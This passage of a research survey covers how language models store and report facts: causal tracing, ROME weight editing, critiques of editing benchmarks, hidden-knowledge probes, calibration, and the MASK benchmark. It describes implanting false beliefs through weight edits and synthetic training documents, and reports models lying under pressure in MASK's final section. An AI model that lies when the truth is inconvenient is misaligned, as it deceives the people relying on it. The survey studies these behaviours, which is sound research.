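1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts Seattle. The researchers save its internal state at every token and layer.
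2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and the probability of Seattle falls.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the model carry on from there.

If the probability of Seattle recovers, the restored state must carry information that matters for the answer. For a state $h_i^{(l)}$ at token $i$ and layer $l$, and a correct object $o$, the indirect effect is

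$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o],$$

where the asterisk marks the noisy input.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability that the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL assigned to the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 of those points. One important site was, as expected, in the last layers, just before the answer. A more surprising one was in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring the output of MLP layers there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve what the model has memorized about the subject, and that attention later copies it to the end of the sentence.

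### Writing a new fact into the weights

To test this, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of one MLP layer, $W$, as a store of pairs, so that multiplying $W$ by a key $k$ gives the associated value $v$. The key $k_*$ for a subject is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of its name, averaged over several texts that end with the name. For the new value $v_*$, an optimization looks for a vector that makes the model predict the new object, and penalizes vectors that change how the model completes "[subject] is a". The edit is then a single formula:

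$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ records how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. The edited weight matrix disturbs the other stored pairs less than any other matrix that sends $k_*$ to $v_*$.

A toy case with two dimensions shows what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and let the edit give the key $(1,0)$ the new value $(0,1)$. Then $\Lambda = (-1, 1)$ and

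$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, as intended. The key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$ because it doesn't overlap with the edited key. But the key $(1,1)$, which does overlap with the edited key, now returns $(0,2)$ instead of $(1,1)$. In a real model, editing a fact about one physicist can therefore change what the model returns for another if their keys are similar.

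Meng and colleagues built a dataset, CounterFact, to detect spillover and edits that work for only one wording. It has 21,919 records, based on ParaRel, and each specifies a false fact to insert, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, to which the model initially assigns a low probability. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the false answer is more probable than the true one. The paraphrase score is the same measure for other wordings. The neighborhood score is the share of related subjects, such as other physicists, for which the true answer remains more probable than the false one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low result on any one of them lowers it sharply.

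| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons was barely better than making no edit. Fine-tuning inserted the fact but also changed the answers for most neighbors. ROME did well on all three measures. But efficacy is a lenient measure, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one and need not be the model's answer.

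### What a successful edit says about storage

ROME worked best at about the depth where causal tracing had found its largest average effects, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this inference one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how well ROME worked at the same layers. If editing works because it reaches the place where the fact is stored, it should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

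They found no such relationship. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly all edits succeed, there is little variation left for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at the last layer. The high success rates also undermine the argument from editing to storage, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there before. Writing a new answer into layer 6 may override whatever the model retrieves elsewhere.

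Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to causal tracing. In one, which they call fact forcing, the edit has to make the model give the correct answer from a noisy subject. Tracing partly predicted success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. They consider tracing a reasonable way to study where information appears during a prediction, but object to using it to decide where to edit.

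### Grammar, synonyms and reversed facts

Niu and colleagues tested whether the neurons that Dai's method finds are specific to facts. They applied the method to grammar, using sentences that need "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. In BERT, it found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. These neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and the grammatical information was concentrated to a similar degree.

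Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which is not a plural form but occurs more often with plural nouns. Across four sets of sentences, such edits reversed BERT's preference for the grammatical form in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", regularities in which words go together, and that these don't amount to knowledge.

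They also ran two harder tests of ROME. One checked whether a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada would also answer "Canada" when asked which country's capital is Rome. The other checked whether a model would call Anaxagoras a linguist after an edit changed his field from philosophy to linguistics.

| ROME edits | Direct question | Related wording (field to occupation) | Reversed question (capitals) |
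|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96–100% | 52% | 24–25% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 58% | 33–34% |

In another example, an edit made GPT-2 XL name a lawyer as the person to see for a toothache, but the model still named a dentist for "tooth pain".

The result for reversed questions is less damaging than it looks. Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME's edits run in one direction and that changing both directions takes two edits. The network may also store the original fact as two separate associations, in which case the edit changed one and left the other. And "Rome is the capital of" has a true completion, Italy, which the edit did not contradict. The failures with synonyms are harder to explain away, because someone who learned that Anaxagoras worked in linguistics would not need to learn separately that he was a linguist.

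### Neurons that follow the wording

Dai's filter keeps only neurons that several wordings of a fact share. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, dropped the filter and measured how much the neurons overlap between wordings. For each fact in ParaRel, they found the important neurons for each wording separately, then computed the fraction of these neurons that appeared for more than one wording.

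Three attribution methods all placed 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B below the threshold for consistent storage, compared with 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the overlap in neurons between wordings of a fact was low regardless. In Llama 3 8B, about 3% of the neurons for an inconsistent fact recurred across wordings, and only 16% to 19% did for facts classed as consistent.

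Erasing neurons led to the same conclusion. When Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact, the effect barely carried over to other wordings (a score of 0.04 out of 1, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts). Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues propose that the neurons are tied more to the query than to the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. For inconsistent facts, researchers who use a single template would find the neurons for that template and could mistake them for the location of the fact.

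Several groups of neurons may also be able to produce the same answer independently. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the same team looked for such groups using questions in LAMA's format. In GPT-2, the probability of the correct answer fell by less than 20% as long as one group remained active, and by roughly 40% to 60% when the team suppressed them all. Each group also helped store other facts. These results fit Christiano's doubts about the first experiments, because suppressing a few neurons can leave a fact mostly available and damage unrelated facts.

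### Whether edits last in use

LAMA's answers are one token long, so a tester can just read the model's first word. Most real answers are longer, and editing studies have commonly scored them by teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester appends the correct answer to the question and checks the model's prediction for each token in a single pass. Suppose an edit is meant to teach a model that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. Even if the model gets "Horacio" wrong, the correct first name is already in its input when it predicts "Coppola". In ordinary use, the model would continue from its own wrong first token, and the rest of the answer would be wrong too.

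Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this kind of test with one closer to ordinary use, in which the model writes its answer freely and stops on its own, and a separate language model judges the answer. They edited one fact at a time, using questions the model had answered wrongly. The results below are for Llama 2 7B Chat. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts, MEND trains a second network to predict the weight changes, and WISE and GRACE add separate memory components.

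| Method | Teacher forcing | Free generation | Free generation, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 12.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 8.7% |

The editing methods averaged 38.5% in free generation, against about 96% in the usual tests. GRACE and WISE lowered the average, mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then continued with something wrong. ROME did better, reaching 83.6% on CounterFact, but fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on any theory of where facts are stored, scored slightly higher on these questions.

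Repeated editing is much harder. When Yang and colleagues applied edits one after another to the same model, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that existing methods often do well under teacher forcing but still degrade substantially in free generation after large weight changes.

An edit should also change the model's answers about facts that follow from it. Niu and colleagues cite a test by Yao and colleagues in which an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then name Boston instead of Dublin as the city where he studied. Edited models got such inferences right about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple paraphrases.

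*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) set stricter requirements. It tested whether an implanted fact affects estimates several logical steps away, whether it survives when the model examines its own answer or a user challenges it, and whether probing classifiers, small separate models trained to read the network's internal activations, classify it as a genuine fact. Editing methods based on locating facts failed to implant them deeply, as did stating the fact in the prompt. Standard editing tests would miss such failures because they score only the text a model produces and don't check whether the new fact has replaced the old one internally, as *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out.

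Slocum and colleagues implanted new facts by training models on many machine-written documents that took those facts for granted. By their measures, the implanted facts often behaved like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle and looked different from genuine knowledge inside the network. This method doesn't require finding where the old fact was stored.

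## Studies that compare what a model knows with what it says

To study honesty, researchers need a definition of knowledge that allows a model to know one thing and say another. LAMA's definition does not allow this, because it counts a model as not knowing any fact it gets wrong.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports that when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave BMW a probability of 76% and Volvo about 1%. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model may never have learned about the bus (ignorance), or it may have learned about it and would answer correctly if the question mentioned a bus (failed elicitation). In a different setting, such as one where it was instructed to promote BMW, it might have the right answer available and still give the wrong one (misreporting). LAMA would score all three as zero,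 although only misreporting is a failure of honesty.

### Ranking answers from inside the model

Gekhman and colleagues cite LAMA as an example of judging knowledge by a single answer, and they score a whole set of candidate answers instead. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ contain every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

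$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right].$$

The result depends on the scoring function $S$. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it generates the answer, or that it labels the answer correct when prompted to check it. A probing classifier computes the internal score from the model's internal state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. Hidden knowledge is present if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score does.

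| Candidate maker of the Volvo B58 | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

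By this definition, the model has perfect internal knowledge of who makes the bus. "Perfect" here means only that the classifier ranks the answers correctly. It gives even the best answer a probability below one half.

The team ran the test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The classifier beat the best external score for every model and relation, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

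### Does the classifier supply the knowledge?

A probing classifier learns from labelled examples, so it could add information of its own, as the trained prompts for LAMA did. Gekhman and colleagues took several steps against this. They removed test questions from the training set, and for questions about marriages they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was the answer to a test question. They chose relations with so many possible answers that learning the common ones would help little. They took the wrong answers for training from the model itself, because a classifier could reject invented ones just for being improbable. They trained only on questions the model usually answers correctly, because otherwise the classifier might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer instead of which answer is right. They did not test whether these last two risks were real.

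These steps don't show how well a classifier would do with only the text of the questions and answers. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which cites LAMA, gives some reason to think it might do well. The paper uses separate text-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors, to predict whether GPT-4o mini would correctly judge a fact, without using GPT-4o mini's internal states. On one dataset the best embedding model was right 91% of the time, compared with 67% for always predicting the more common outcome. For GPT-4o on another dataset, the best accuracy was only 60%, compared with 51% for the same baseline. Predicting whether a model will get a fact right is also easier than picking the right answer from a list, so these results don't explain away the 40% gap.

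*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model's own internal states predict the correctness of its answers better than other models' states do. It reports an advantage of about 5% for the model's own states on factual questions where the models disagreed, and no advantage in mathematics. This is better evidence that some of the information is internal to the model, but the advantage is small.

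Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They use logic puzzles rather than LAMA's facts, but the problem of inferring knowledge from answers is the same. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model always said yes. A probing classifier separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid case scores above a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing. Without any classifier, the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.89. The model scored yes above no on every question, but by a wider margin when yes was right. Moving the cut-off between yes and no raised its accuracy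 from 50% to 81%.

This objection is weaker against *Inside-Out*. A general bias towards yes doesn't change the order of the candidates, and Gekhman and colleagues already compared their classifier with the model's own judgment of each answer, which was consistently the best of the external scores. But Villuri and colleagues also found that when models write free answers, ten features of the visible text can predict correctness as well as a probing classifier does. Any study of hidden knowledge would therefore benefit from a text-only comparison.

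### Errors at the first token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that models know but fail to give, without reading the models' internal states. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Random first tokens lowered accuracy.

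The hint gives away part of the answer, so a corrected answer could still be a good guess. To check, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and were equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct tokens more confidently, which suggests that they recognized them. By reasoning before they answered, the models could also fix most of the errors that the hint corrected.

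Sok and colleagues cite LAMA as early evidence that models store facts. Their result affects how to interpret LAMA's scores, because LAMA's answers are one token long and so it tests only the step at which these errors occur. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected a similar share of them, between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest models. Sok and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues, which found that frontier models are limited more by recall than by what they have stored. These findings don't show what a particular model has learned, and *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes studies of both outputs and internal states for rarely checking what the model saw in training.

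### Facts a model uses without stating them

A model can also know two facts and fail to combine them. Riedel studied this with Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), which cites LAMA and ROME as evidence that models store facts. One of their prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is ___". To complete it in two steps, a model must identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name, and then recall his mother.

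To test the first step, the team took the internal state $\mathbf{x}^{l}$ at layer $l$, at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". They passed it through the model's final output step and read off the log probability of the first token of the singer's name:

$$\text{EntRec}^{l} = \log \text{softmax}\left(\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}^{l})\, W_U\right)_{\text{Stevie}},$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns internal states into scores for tokens. If the model identifies the singer, this value should be higher for "Superstition" than for "Thriller", which is by someone else. To test the second step, they nudged $\mathbf{x}^{l}$ in the direction that raises the value fastest. If the model uses the singer's identity, its output should move closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is ___".

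Yang and colleagues ran 45,595 such prompts on three sizes of Llama 2. At the best layer, changing the song had the expected effect in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, where chance is 50%. The nudge had the expected effect in 64% and 61% of cases, so the second step did not improve with model size. Both effects occurred in 46% of cases for the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. These figures are modest evidence that the model reasons in two steps, because they reflect only the direction of each effect and come from the most favorable layer. Yang and colleagues point out that the model may also combine facts by routes that their test can't detect.

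The follow-up measured answers instead, using questions without the shortcuts described earlier. Yang and colleagues wrote several templates by hand for each relation, citing LAMA for this practice, and counted only questions where the model knew both facts separately. GPT-4o combined the two facts in 84.5% of cases when the unstated intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5.7% when it was a year. Its overall rate was 7.6%, mostly because the intermediate answer was a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions. When GPT-4o could write out the intermediate step, the overall rate rose to 92.8%. A wrong answer to an indirect question is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the facts needed to answer it.

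Later work suggests that this weakness is hard to remove through training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on artificial facts. A standard transformer answered almost no two-step questions if the intermediate entity had not appeared in a two-step question during training. A new design that passes the intermediate entity on as a token did much better. But when they trained it to predict every token, as is normal for language models, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it still recalled both facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt stated the facts, for example that one person was born in the same year as another. Transformers with 8 billion parameters still chose the correct birth year from three options only about half the time, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over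 guessing.

### Confidence as a sign of ignorance

A wrong answer does less harm if the model's confidence is low. LAMA discards the model's confidence, so it could not distinguish BERT's near tie over Conti's birthplace from its firm answer about where Adam died. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) cites LAMA as the origin of the field and uses BEAR's facts to test whether confidence is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

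For 21 autoregressive and 8 masked language models, they turned the scores of the candidate statements into probabilities and took the highest as the model's confidence. They sorted the answers by confidence into 20 equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. With one template, the gap was 45 percentage points for BERT-base and 9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Most models were overconfident, especially the masked ones.

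The best estimate used five wordings of each fact:

$$C(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}]\; p_i,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the chosen answer, and $\tilde{y}_i$ and $p_i$ are the answer and confidence under wording $i$. If three wordings give the chosen answer with 90% confidence each and two give something else, the estimate is 54%. This reduced the gap to 22 points for BERT-base and 5 for Llama. Simply counting how many wordings agreed worked less well, and for BERT-base it was a worse guide than assigning 50% to every answer. This fits the earlier finding that a model can be consistent and wrong.

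The researchers calculated these confidences over a fixed list of answers, so they don't show whether a model would express uncertainty to a user. Adding words of confidence to the statements had inconsistent effects. For example, "certainly" made two Gemma 3 models less overconfident.

### Lying under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test directly for misreporting. They define lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, intending someone to accept it as true, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but honest. The paper does not cite LAMA, but like LAMA it has to infer what a model knows from its answers.

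Each of its 1,500 examples is about a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The team first puts the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as writing a press statement or continuing a draft that contains falsehoods. The prompts, which people wrote, don't directly tell the model to lie. The team then asks the model about the proposition neutrally three times to establish what it believes, and adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If these answers conflict, the team records no belief and doesn't count a lie. A second language model extracts what each answer claims about the proposition, and a program compares the claims. On 150 examples that the team labelled by hand, the results agreed with the labels 86.4% of the time.

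| Model | Honest | Lied | Lied at least once in ten tries | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

In the remaining cases the model evaded the question or had no stable belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest honesty rate, but the models all date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The separation of honesty from accuracy is the more lasting result. Models trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lied more often (0.60). Small models like Llama 3.2 1B contribute to the second figure because they often have no belief to contradict. The link between computing power and lying weakened when the team left out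 such cases, and over ten tries it disappeared. Greater knowledge did not make the models more honest, but there is only weak evidence that it makes them less honest.

The benchmark's scenarios are written to include an intent to deceive, but it doesn't test whether the model has that intent. Someone could object that a model drafting a false press statement is following instructions or playing a part. Ren and colleagues excluded obvious fiction. They also removed the pressure afterwards and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases, so it could usually identify the false statement as false.

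To support the idea that models have beliefs, Ren and colleagues cite the ROME paper as evidence that a model uses an encoded fact consistently across prompts. The later editing studies make that doubtful as a general rule, but MASK depends on it less than the citation suggests, because it checks each belief with several questions. MASK's main weakness is that if a model knew the truth but gave the same false answer to neutral questions as under pressure, the benchmark would record an honest mistake. Detecting the lie would take evidence from inside the model. If that evidence came from a probing classifier, researchers would first have to show that the classifier was detecting what the model knows and not what the classifier itself had learned in training.
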